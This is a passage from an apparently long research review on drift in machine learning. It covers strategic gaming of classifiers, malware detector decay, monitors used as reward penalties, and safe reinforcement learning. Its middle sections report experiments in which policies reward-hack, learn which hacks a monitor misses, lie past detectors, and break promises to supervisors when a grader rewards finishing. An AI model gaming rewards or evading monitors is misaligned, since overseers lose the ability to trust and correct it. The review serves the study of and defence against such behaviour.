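| 0.5 | Game it | Game both, for a total cost of 1 |
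| 1.5 | Game it | Game neither |
| 3 | Don't game it | Game neither |

Randomising changes the outcome only in the middle row, where neither gaming one classifier nor gaming both is worth the effort on average. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern with pairs of decision trees on three datasets about house prices, credit and card fraud. Accuracy under gaming rose by up to 8 to 15 percentage points when gaming was moderately hard, but the gain disappeared when gaming was very hard or very easy. These are the largest gaps on a single split of the data, so typical gains would be smaller.

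Mixing more than two classifiers added little benefit and sometimes reduced accuracy. In the example with the cut-off of 7, randomising would not help, because the fixed cut-off already gets every decision right. Randomising can also do harm if the people it deters are mostly qualified, and it treats identical applicants differently.

Another way to create uncertainty is to use one fixed classifier and keep it secret. At first this worked at least as well as the published mixture, but the advantage didn't last once people shared their results. On the card fraud data, its accuracy fell below the mixture's within 100 shared decisions. The mixture kept its advantage because people who know its probabilities still don't know which classifier will make the next decision.

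### Field evidence from Android malware

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly malware detectors go out of date, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Cross-validation, the usual test, divides the apps at random, so a detector may train on apps newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* instead trained two published detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

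They scored the detectors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). One detector's score fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58 on the later apps, and the other's fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

The share of malicious apps in the data also affects the scores. When the researchers made 90% of both the training and test apps malicious, the first detector scored 0.94 and the second 0.96, even on later apps. Most Android apps are harmless, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would perform in use. The same two problems can inflate a reward model's validation accuracy.

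An extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also titled *TESSERACT*, followed a linear detector and a neural network for four years after training. Both detectors used the same input features, and the study covered 259,230 apps. The table gives each detector's average F1 for each year without updates.

| Detector | Cross-validation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
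| Linear | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The neural network was slightly more robust in the second year but not over the whole period. In the earlier study, a neural network had seemed clearly more robust, but that study's test period was only two years.

Kan and colleagues then retrained the detectors every month. In one version they labelled every new app, and in the others they labelled only a small share, choosing the apps for which the detector's predictions were least certain.

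| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Linear, average F1 | Neural network, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. The study cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1% (1,993 apps) takes 25 days, and labelling all 201,490 takes almost seven years.

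These results may somewhat overstate how well retraining works. The labels came from antivirus programs. Earlier research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that these programs take about a year to settle on a stable label for an app. A company that retrains every month would have to use less reliable labels for its newest apps.

Malware detectors decayed more slowly outside Android. A detector for malicious Windows programs, trained on three months of data, averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, although ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

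### Ordinary change or deliberate adaptation?

The Android experiments can't show how fast malware authors adapt, because the researchers tested their detectors on apps that already existed. No malware author could have responded to those particular detectors, so the drift lacks the second mark of adversarial drift. Malware authors may have been adapting to other detectors with similar features. But Android itself and the kinds of malware in circulation were also changing, and harmless apps were starting to use new functions.

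In the extended study, recall fell from the start while precision held steady for two years. This fits with malware changing more than harmless apps did, but it would also happen if new malware families appeared for reasons unrelated to detection.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers because existing datasets couldn't contain attacks on their classifiers. They kept the legitimate inputs fixed, so their experiments contain only deliberate adaptation. A live detector faces both deliberate adaptation and other drift, and it might decay faster than the Android results suggest because attackers can respond to it directly.

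To distinguish ordinary change from adaptation to a detector, a company would need to compare detectors. If it ran two different detectors on randomly chosen halves of its users, ordinary change would affect both halves alike, while attackers who adapted to one detector would change only what that half received. Developers can make a cleaner comparison in RLHF by training two copies of a policy on the same prompts against different reward models. Changes that appear in only one copy, and reappear when the run is repeated with new random seeds, depend on the reward model.

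### How far a policy resembles an adversary

Strategic classification requires only that people respond to what the classifier rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a policy do the same, so the theory applies whether or not the policy wants anything. The second mark of adversarial drift therefore fits a policy well.

Predict-Detect relies on legitimate inputs staying much the same, whereas training against a reward model is supposed to change good outputs as well as bad ones. Strategic classification also treats every change as cosmetic, like buying books and leaving them unread in an attic. But a policy that rewrites a summary may have improved it, so a defence that simply discouraged change would also prevent learning.

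A policy gets much more feedback than most attackers. A spammer may learn only whether a message got through, but in RLHF every sampled output receives a score that feeds into the next update. In each of Lyu and colleagues' core runs, for example, the judge graded 76,800 answers. Lowd and Meek asked how an attacker learns about a hidden classifier, but that question hardly arises here because training gives the policy the information it needs.

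The KL penalty deters gaming much as the effort of evading a detector does, but the trainer sets its strength. If the reference policy writes a certain response once in a thousand samples, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A penalty weight of 0.1 then subtracts 0.69 points of reward, so the policy gains by switching to that response only if it scores more than 0.69 points above the policy's usual average. With no penalty, any advantage is enough, much as no cut-off works when adversaries can change their behavior without effort. The penalty depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy, not on how bad it is, so it also discourages rare responses that are excellent.

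Raising the cut-off has no direct counterpart for an ordinary reward model, because only the differences between its scores matter. It could work for a judge that accepts or rejects answers, because a stricter standard changes which answers earn a reward.

Randomising probably helps a trainer less than it helps a bank. If training picks one of two reward models at random to score each output, the policy's reward averages out over many samples to the mean of the two models' scores. This is close to training against an average of reward models, as Wolf and colleagues did in some of their runs. Any benefit would have to come from the reward models making different mistakes.

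A developer could more easily imitate the hidden model in Predict-Detect, by keeping a second reward model out of training and watching for outputs that only the first one scores highly. The two models would need different weaknesses, which is harder to arrange when both read the same text than when each uses its own set of features. Like a monitor, the second model would also become much less useful if its scores became part of the reward.

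Game theory usually assumes that the adversary finds the best response. A policy, however, changes in small steps and, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, tends to first exploit the reward model's flaws that it already triggers often. Worst-case theory may therefore be too pessimistic about a short run. It becomes more relevant over a longer run, because the policy has time to find weaknesses that it rarely triggers at first.

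The trainer also has powers that defenders in security lack. Critics of the early spam game objected that a defender can't know an attacker's aims and costs, but a trainer sets the policy's objective and can read every output. The trainer can also make the updates smaller, stop the run or return the policy to an earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint doesn't change the reward model, though, so if training resumes with the same scores, the policy is likely to find the same flaw again.

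## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward?

A monitor flags unwanted behaviour in a policy's outputs or internal states. Its verdicts don't affect the policy's updates if developers only read them, but when each flag lowers the reward, training favours whatever leads to fewer flags. The policy may then show less of the unwanted behaviour, or more of the kind the monitor misses. Experiments have produced both outcomes, and a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which one would occur.

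### Observing and penalising

Suppose a programming task gives 3 points for passing a set of tests, and a policy can pass either by solving the problem or by cheating. If the monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward, every successful cheat earns 3 points. Training may make cheating more common, but it doesn't favour the cheats that the monitor misses. Now suppose each flag subtracts 3 points. A flagged cheat earns nothing, while a missed cheat still earns 3, the same as an honest solution. Training then reinforces missed cheats as well as honest solutions, so the monitor faces adversarial drift.

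Developers can also act on a verdict without training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a test for whether a model is aligned, meaning it has the aims its developers intended. Suppose 10 in 100 training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If each method is used once, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass. Developers who try methods at random and discard every model that fails will therefore get an aligned model half the time, after five or six attempts on average.

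If developers instead train the models with a penalty for failing the test, and any misaligned model can pass after a small change, nearly all the models pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned then probably returns to about 10%. The post concedes that discarding models that fail achieves little when aligned models are very rare and the test is weak.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test can also make aligned models more common. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

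(odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned models) / (pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. If training on the test made it useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would be better off training on it. According to the reply, attempts may also not be independent, since the same community devises the training methods, which may share the same flaws. Both posts use hypothetical numbers, so experiments are needed to measure how much training degrades a real monitor.

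### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda cite Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025) for the general finding that policies can learn to evade monitors that penalise them. Wong and colleagues wanted to know what makes this evasion more or less likely.

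The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with a flaw in the reward. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. In the programming task, an answer could pass the tests without solving the problem. In the medical task, the model got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the biography task, the reward gave too much weight to detail, which encouraged invented facts. Each experiment had ten runs with different random seeds.

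One monitor was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model that read the answers. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. A flag subtracted as much reward as a correct answer added. In the programming task, most runs with either monitor still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the policy's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

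They explained the success of the 90% monitor by comparing expected rewards. A working program earns 0.5 points for its format and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 3. When hacking typically began, the policy solved about 35% of problems honestly.

- Hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average.
- An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, where the last term is the cost of false alarms.

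The table applies the same calculation to the other monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
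| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Evasion therefore doesn't explain all of the real monitors' failure. The judge was 86% accurate mostly because it raised few false alarms. It missed a third of the hacks, so hacking earned about as much reward as honest work from the start. With the probe, hacking earned more reward than honest work from the start.

But missed hacks can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy made hacking even more attractive relative to honest work than the judge did, yet performed at least as well. The remaining difference is that its errors were random, so the policy couldn't learn which hacks it would miss. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, and as the policy learns them, the monitor flags a smaller share of hacks and the reward for hacking rises towards the full 3.5 points.

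A lie detector raises the same problem. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used one to help label training data for models with up to 8 billion parameters. A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, lying scores 2 − 3t on average, so honesty scores higher once t exceeds a third. But a policy that tells only lies the detector misses still scores 2 every time.

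In some settings, policies that generated new answers during training lied more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. They became honest when the detector was sensitive enough or the KL penalty was strong enough. The KL penalty helped because the reference model was honest. Policies trained with direct preference optimisation lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities, presumably because training on a fixed set of answers gave them little chance to explore.

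### What made penalties work better

Policies solved more test problems when trained with a stronger judge, although the judges' accuracy before training didn't predict this. On labelled programming answers, the original judge was 85.7% accurate and the more capable GLM 5.1 was 85.2%, and both caught about 67% of hacks. After training, policies penalised by the original judge solved 12.7% of test problems, compared with 19.4% for those penalised by GLM 5.1. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but Wong and colleagues compared only four judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped the original judge but hurt GLM 5.1.

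Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't fully protect it. The original judge's accuracy dropped by 43% in three runs that it penalised. The accuracy of the other three judges, which played no part in those runs, dropped by 30% to 34%. A hidden second model, as in Predict-Detect, could therefore share many of the penalising model's weaknesses.

Small penalties didn't suppress hacking. Larger and more frequent ones suppressed it better, but when the monitor was a probe, they also led to more evasion. In the most extreme setting, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. The answers became useless in 40% of those runs.

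Developers can also leave flagged answers out of the update instead of penalising them. This reduced evasion of probes but didn't reliably prevent hacking. Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking. Training still reinforced closely related answers that fell outside the study's definition of a hack, and no penalty discouraged the hacks themselves.

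Easier problems reduced hacking with and without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking on the standard problems, which the policy initially solved 20% of the time, compared with six of ten on a set it initially solved 49% of the time. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems hardly changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

The expected-reward calculation suggests one reason. If the policy solves a share s of problems and the monitor's errors are random, honest attempts have a higher expected reward than hacking when the monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2. That threshold is 90% when the policy solves a fifth of the problems and 75% when it solves half. Even without a monitor, hacking gains less on easy problems, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

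Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge, and when the monitor was a probe, they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. In the medical task, the improved judge cut the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and the improved probe cut it by 22.4. Both brought the rate down to about what it was in training without the flaw.

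In the biography task, the basic monitors had no effect. The improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9. With the improved judge, only 32% of the claims in a typical biography were correct, compared with 11% after unmonitored training and 49% after training with a sound reward. The judge prevented the extreme cases that counted as hacking but did not fully offset the faulty reward's effect on accuracy.

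All these results come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers knew the flaw in each task beforehand and used labelled examples from the medical and biography tasks to set the probes' thresholds.

### A penalised monitor that kept working

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained a monitor on the internal activations of a 20-billion-parameter coding model before that model had learned to hack, using examples written by another model, and then froze the monitor. When the monitor's flags lowered the reward, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs. The policies also solved more held-out problems honestly than policies trained without the monitor. At the end of training, the monitor still detected nearly all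 of a set of known hacks.

The result depended on how the penalty entered training. In other runs, the researchers added the monitor's score directly to the loss, so each update changed the policy's parameters in the direction that lowered the score. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged known hacks. A penalty in the reward gives the policy less information, because it shows only which sampled outputs scored better.

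This monitor was also far more sensitive than those of Wong and colleagues. In a test on 553 answers from a model that had learned to hack, it caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. It was trained on examples of the exploits available in the task, so the result is only weak evidence that it would catch hacks developers haven't anticipated. A simpler probe trained on the same examples suppressed hacking equally well, which suggests the examples mattered more than the monitor's design. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't know whether a much longer run would require an updated monitor.

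### What a near-zero score means

If a monitor's score falls to zero during training, the behaviour may have disappeared or the monitor may no longer detect it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found both low and very high rates of hacking at the same score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test. Hidden tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether a program worked more generally.

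Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the policy had settled on its final answer, since the main hack in this task was available from the start. One monitor checked at five points and the other at one. Each was used to train three policies that differed only in their random seed. All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero. The table shows the share of programs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

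| Monitor | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| One point | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |

The average score was no better as a guide, and only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. With the one-point monitor, the average score was 0.020 in the run with the most hacking and 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

A low score was unusually easy to reach in this setup because the penalty applied only to answers that scored above their group's average, so no answer lost reward if the whole group had the same score. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour.

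A third monitor, a probe, failed for a more ordinary reason. Zhou and Tao had tested it before training at one position in the text, where it did well, but during training they read it at another, where it gave no useful signal. Its score was almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended with at least 95% hacking.

A probe can also get worse while the policy behaves well. In one of Wong and colleagues' programming runs, the policy never began to hack, and the share of answers that the probe flagged, all of them false alarms, fell from about 60% to almost none. But on a separate set of known hacks, the share that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed many hacks if the policy had started hacking later. Behavioural tests alone would not have revealed this, because both the behaviour and the score looked ideal.

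### Does longer training make a policy follow its grader?

A policy can learn a monitor's individual weaknesses without having a general tendency to please whatever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this general tendency, which it calls reward-seeking, and counts monitors among the graders a model might try to satisfy. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want.

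The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against the users'. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

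The four checkpoints tested came from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

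In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards finishing | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a test that involved falsifying reports. A policy like this could behave well when it expects honesty to earn reward and differently when it doesn't, so good behaviour under a monitor that penalises misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

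The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader. In the early checkpoint, for instance, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

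## What can safe reinforcement learning guarantee under drift?

Theorems in safe reinforcement learning bound how much reward a policy loses, and how far it exceeds a safety limit, while conditions change. These bounds are useful only if the total change is small compared with the length of the run. Most of them also assume that the policy doesn't cause the drift and that the recorded costs are accurate. Neither assumption fits a policy that trains against a learned scorer.

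### A limit on cost

In the monitor experiments, each flag subtracted points from the reward. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps reward and cost separate. A constrained decision process is a Markov decision process in which every action also has a cost, and the goal is to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the developer sets. For a chatbot, the reward might measure helpfulness, each harmful answer might cost 1, and d might allow 20 harmful answers in 1,000.

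A primal-dual method turns this into an ordinary objective by putting a price μ on cost:

reward − μ × (cost − d)

Training adjusts the policy to raise this objective. It also raises the weight on the safety constraint when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. If the limit is 20 harmful answers per 1,000 and the chatbot gives 35, the weight keeps rising until the rate falls to 20. The weight of a KL penalty, by contrast, is usually fixed.

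### Measuring drift and its consequences

Under drift, the rewards, the costs and the effects of actions can change from one episode to the next. The variation budget B is the total size of these changes over the run. If the reward for an answer drops from 0.8 to 0.5 and later returns to 0.8, that adds 0.6 to B, whether the changes are sudden or gradual.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for each separate episode:

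dynamic regret = sum over episodes of (best reward available within the limit − reward earned)

Suppose labellers prefer long summaries for 500 episodes and short ones for the next 500. Each summary of the preferred kind earns a reward of 1. The best fixed policy earns 500, while the best policy for each episode earns 1,000. A learner that needs 20 episodes to adapt to each preference earns 960, so its dynamic regret is 40.

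Cumulative constraint violation is the sum of each episode's cost minus the limit over the whole run, or zero if that sum is negative. Episodes can therefore offset one another, so a policy that incurs no cost in half the episodes and twice the limit in the other half has a cumulative violation of zero. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, defend this measure with examples such as energy systems, where supply has to match demand in the long run. It suits a chatbot less well, because harmless answers don't undo the effects of a harmful one.

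### Restarting on purpose

Ding and Lavaei's method is a primal-dual method that regularly discards what it has learned. Each episode goes like this:

1. If L episodes have passed since the last policy restart, the method resets the policy so that every action is equally likely.
2. It makes an action more probable if its estimated future reward is high and its estimated future cost, multiplied by the current price, is low.
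3. It runs the policy for one episode and records the rewards and costs of the actions taken.
4. It raises or lowers the price according to whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit.
5. It re-estimates future rewards and costs, using only data since the last data restart, which happens every W episodes. Rarely tried actions get a bonus, so that the policy keeps exploring.

For problems with a finite number of states and actions, and M episodes, Ding and Lavaei prove that with high probability both the dynamic regret and the constraint violation are at most proportional to

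M^(2/3) × B^(1/3)

ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. B here also includes the total change in the best policy. Dividing by M gives an average per episode of (B/M)^(1/3). With a fixed B, a run eight times as long therefore halves the bound on the average. For large problems that a set of features describes, the exponent on M rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and halving the average takes a run sixteen times as long.

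The method requires knowledge that developers may not have. They must know B, or an upper limit on it, before the run starts. They must also know a safety margin, an amount by which some policy could stay under the cost limit in every episode. The bound is inversely proportional to this margin, so it is too loose to be useful if the cost limit is ever hard to meet.

If the margin is unknown, developers can instead supply the amount by which the costs and the effects of actions change between one restart and the next. Ding and Lavaei think this suits cases with a good forecast, such as electricity demand. In problems with finitely many states, this version's tightest bound on regret, M^(2/3), comes with a bound of M^(5/6) on constraint violation, while equalising the two gives M^(3/4) for both. Methods that detect change and restart without knowing B exist for problems with no cost limit,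 and Ding and Lavaei leave extending them to constrained problems for future work.

### How much history to keep

A simplified calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose a learner faces T steps and discards its data every W steps. Old data mislead it by up to the amount of drift within a window, and adding this up over all steps gives an error of about B × W. Estimates from W samples also have a random error of about 1/√W, which adds up to T/√W. The total is

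B × W + T/√W

and it is smallest when the two terms' slopes cancel, at

W = (T/2B)^(2/3)

For T = 10,000 and B = 10, the best window is 500^(2/3), or about 63 steps.

| Window | Error from drift | Error from sampling | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 3,162 | 0.33 |
| 63 steps | 630 | 1,260 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 316 | 1.03 |

In this example, a window that is too long does more damage than one that is too short. If B is zero, the best window is the whole run. This fits the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which the simulated labeller's preferences never changed and pooling all the comparisons worked best. Son and colleagues propose a smoother version of the window, which discounts old data gradually instead of cutting it off.

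With the best window, the average error per step is about 1.89 × (B/T)^(1/3), where B is the total drift and T is the number of steps. If B stays at 10 while the run grows from 10,000 steps to 10 million, the average error falls from 0.19 to 0.019. But if drift continues at the same rate, B grows in proportion to T, so B/T stays at 0.001 and the average error stays at 0.19 for a run of any length.

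No method can remove this problem completely. Suppose that every 100 steps, a hidden coin toss decides which of two styles labellers prefer, and the preferred style earns 1 while the other earns 0. A learner can only guess on the first step after each toss, so it loses at least half a point per 100 steps on average. B grows with the number of tosses, and the average loss stays at or above 0.005 per step however long the run. Under steady drift, a theorem can at most guarantee that the error stays within some limit.

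### Forecasting a policy before adopting it

A less demanding approach starts with a policy the developer already finds acceptable and replaces it only if the new policy will probably do at least as well in the future. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents this method, called SPIN.

Forecasts matter under drift because past averages can be misleading. If a new policy would have earned 10, 8, 6 and 4 in the last four episodes, its average of 7 is higher than the 5 an existing policy steadily earns. But if the trend continues, the new policy will earn 2 in the next episode.

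SPIN works in four steps:

1. It estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode, using importance weights like those in the reward model correction of Ackermann and colleagues.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. This step builds on *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), and it avoids having to model the environment itself.
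3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast by randomly flipping the signs of the errors around the curve, refitting the curve to the altered history, and repeating this many times.
4. It searches for a good candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if the lower end of its forecast range is above the upper end of the existing policy's range.

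Suppose the forecast is 0.70 for the candidate, with a lower end of 0.64, and 0.60 for the existing policy, with an upper end of 0.66. SPIN keeps the existing policy because the ranges overlap. The separate test data matter because a search through many candidates will find some that look good by luck.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The target was to keep the chance of adopting a worse policy at or below 5%. The table shows how often each method adopted a worse policy, averaged over a wide range of settings.

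| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no drift failed most often when drift was slow. Fast drift made the data so noisy that the test rarely reached the confidence required to change the policy, but under slow drift it could reach that confidence even when its conclusion was wrong. Slow change is therefore not a good reason to ignore drift. Under drift, SPIN improved on the starting policy about two to three times as much as this test did, although it improved less than the test when there was no drift. SPIN's failure rate was slightly above the target because its guarantee holds only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. In a simulation of diabetes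 treatment, its failure rate again stayed near the target, even though the policies' performance did not follow the smooth trends that SPIN assumes.

SPIN requires a policy's performance to change smoothly. Chandak and colleagues show that small changes in the environment don't guarantee this, because their effects accumulate over an episode. If a reward 100 steps away still counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and the largest possible total is 100, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities can shift a policy's total by almost 10. SPIN also can't handle sudden jumps, and it assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift.

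### Learning new tasks without forgetting old limits

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter goal for agents that face one task after another. An agent must maximize its reward on the current task, keep its costs under the limit on every task so far, and stay close to its earlier performance on old tasks. The researchers assumed the agent knows when a task changes.

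They tested eight algorithms with five random seeds each. In one environment, a simulated running robot had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. In another, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The table shows four of the algorithms. Forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of what it had gained by learning.

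| Method | Runner's reward | Runner's cost | Runner's forgetting | Arm's success rate | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (PPO) | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.24 | 89% | 112,210 |
| With a cost limit (CPO) | 1,536 | 496 | 0.59 | 85% | 68,818 |
| With protection against forgetting (PPO+EWC) | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.24 | 88% | 130,253 |
| With protection and a cost penalty (Safe EWC) | 1,631 | 393 | 0.18 | 14% | 25,014 |

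None of the algorithms did well on everything. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, kept the runner's costs and forgetting low, but it kept the mug upright mainly because it failed at the tasks. The arm's costs also varied so much between tasks and seeds that small differences mean little.

The arm's behaviour at task changes is more informative. When the task switched from the tap to the button, the agent trained with CPO began tipping the mug again, even though the safety rule was the same in both tasks. It did so again the second time it faced the button task. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent forgets its safety limit when the reward changes, but the objects and the movements it needed changed at the same time.

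Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, but the runner's results were identical to those without a cost penalty. They suggest that the other terms outweighed the cost. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a constant in the loss, so it has no gradient and doesn't affect the update. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor score, by contrast, depended on the policy's parameters, and adding it to the loss ruined the monitor.

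### Limits that anticipate change

A fixed safety rule can go out of date even if the goal behind it stays the same. For example, a following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem by having an agent infer current conditions from recent experience, but it assumes that developers know the safe states and actions in advance.

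*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a forecast of driving conditions. The system infers conditions such as traffic density, predicts how they will change, and estimates how little clearance the car might have. It blocks any manoeuvre that would be unsafe under a range of plausible forecasts, and brakes if it finds no safe one. The table shows collision rates in a simulated motorway merge where conditions changed after 30% of episodes.

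| Safety rule | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed | 6.72% |
| Adapted to current conditions | 2.74% |
| Adapted to forecast conditions | 2.03% |
| The same, with a margin for forecast error | 0.21% |

The forecast alone added little to a rule that followed current conditions. The margin for forecast error removed about 90% of the remaining collisions. The full method cut collisions by 87% to 97% in four road layouts, three of them new to it. The figures for individual layouts are less reliable, because the summary's figures for the motorway layout match the average of the detailed results for merging.

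In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tomashevskiy treats the agent's speed of adaptation as a safety limit. The method divides the predicted change in conditions by a threshold based on changes from which the agent recovered quickly during training. If the ratio is above 1, the method tightens the safety rule before the change arrives. For example, it would tighten the rule for a predicted change of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.4, which give a ratio of 1.5.

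In the same merging task, with ten seeds, the method reduced the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%. It's hard to attribute this to better recovery from change, because conditions switched with a probability of one half at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. Without the method, the rate was 6.9% in the first 1,000 steps after a change and 7.0% between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it, which also suggests that the measure didn't isolate recovery.

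*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) combines forecasts and adaptation speed with a running safety budget. If an agent has 10 units of this budget left for 100 steps, it may use about 0.1 per step, and less when the forecast is risky. Violations fell from 165.1 with no rule to 4.8 with a fixed rule and 1.6 with the adaptive one, while reward fell from 178 to 119 and 110, respectively. The fixed rule alone achieved 98% of the adaptive rule's reduction in violations. The adaptive system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do.

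### When the policy causes the drift

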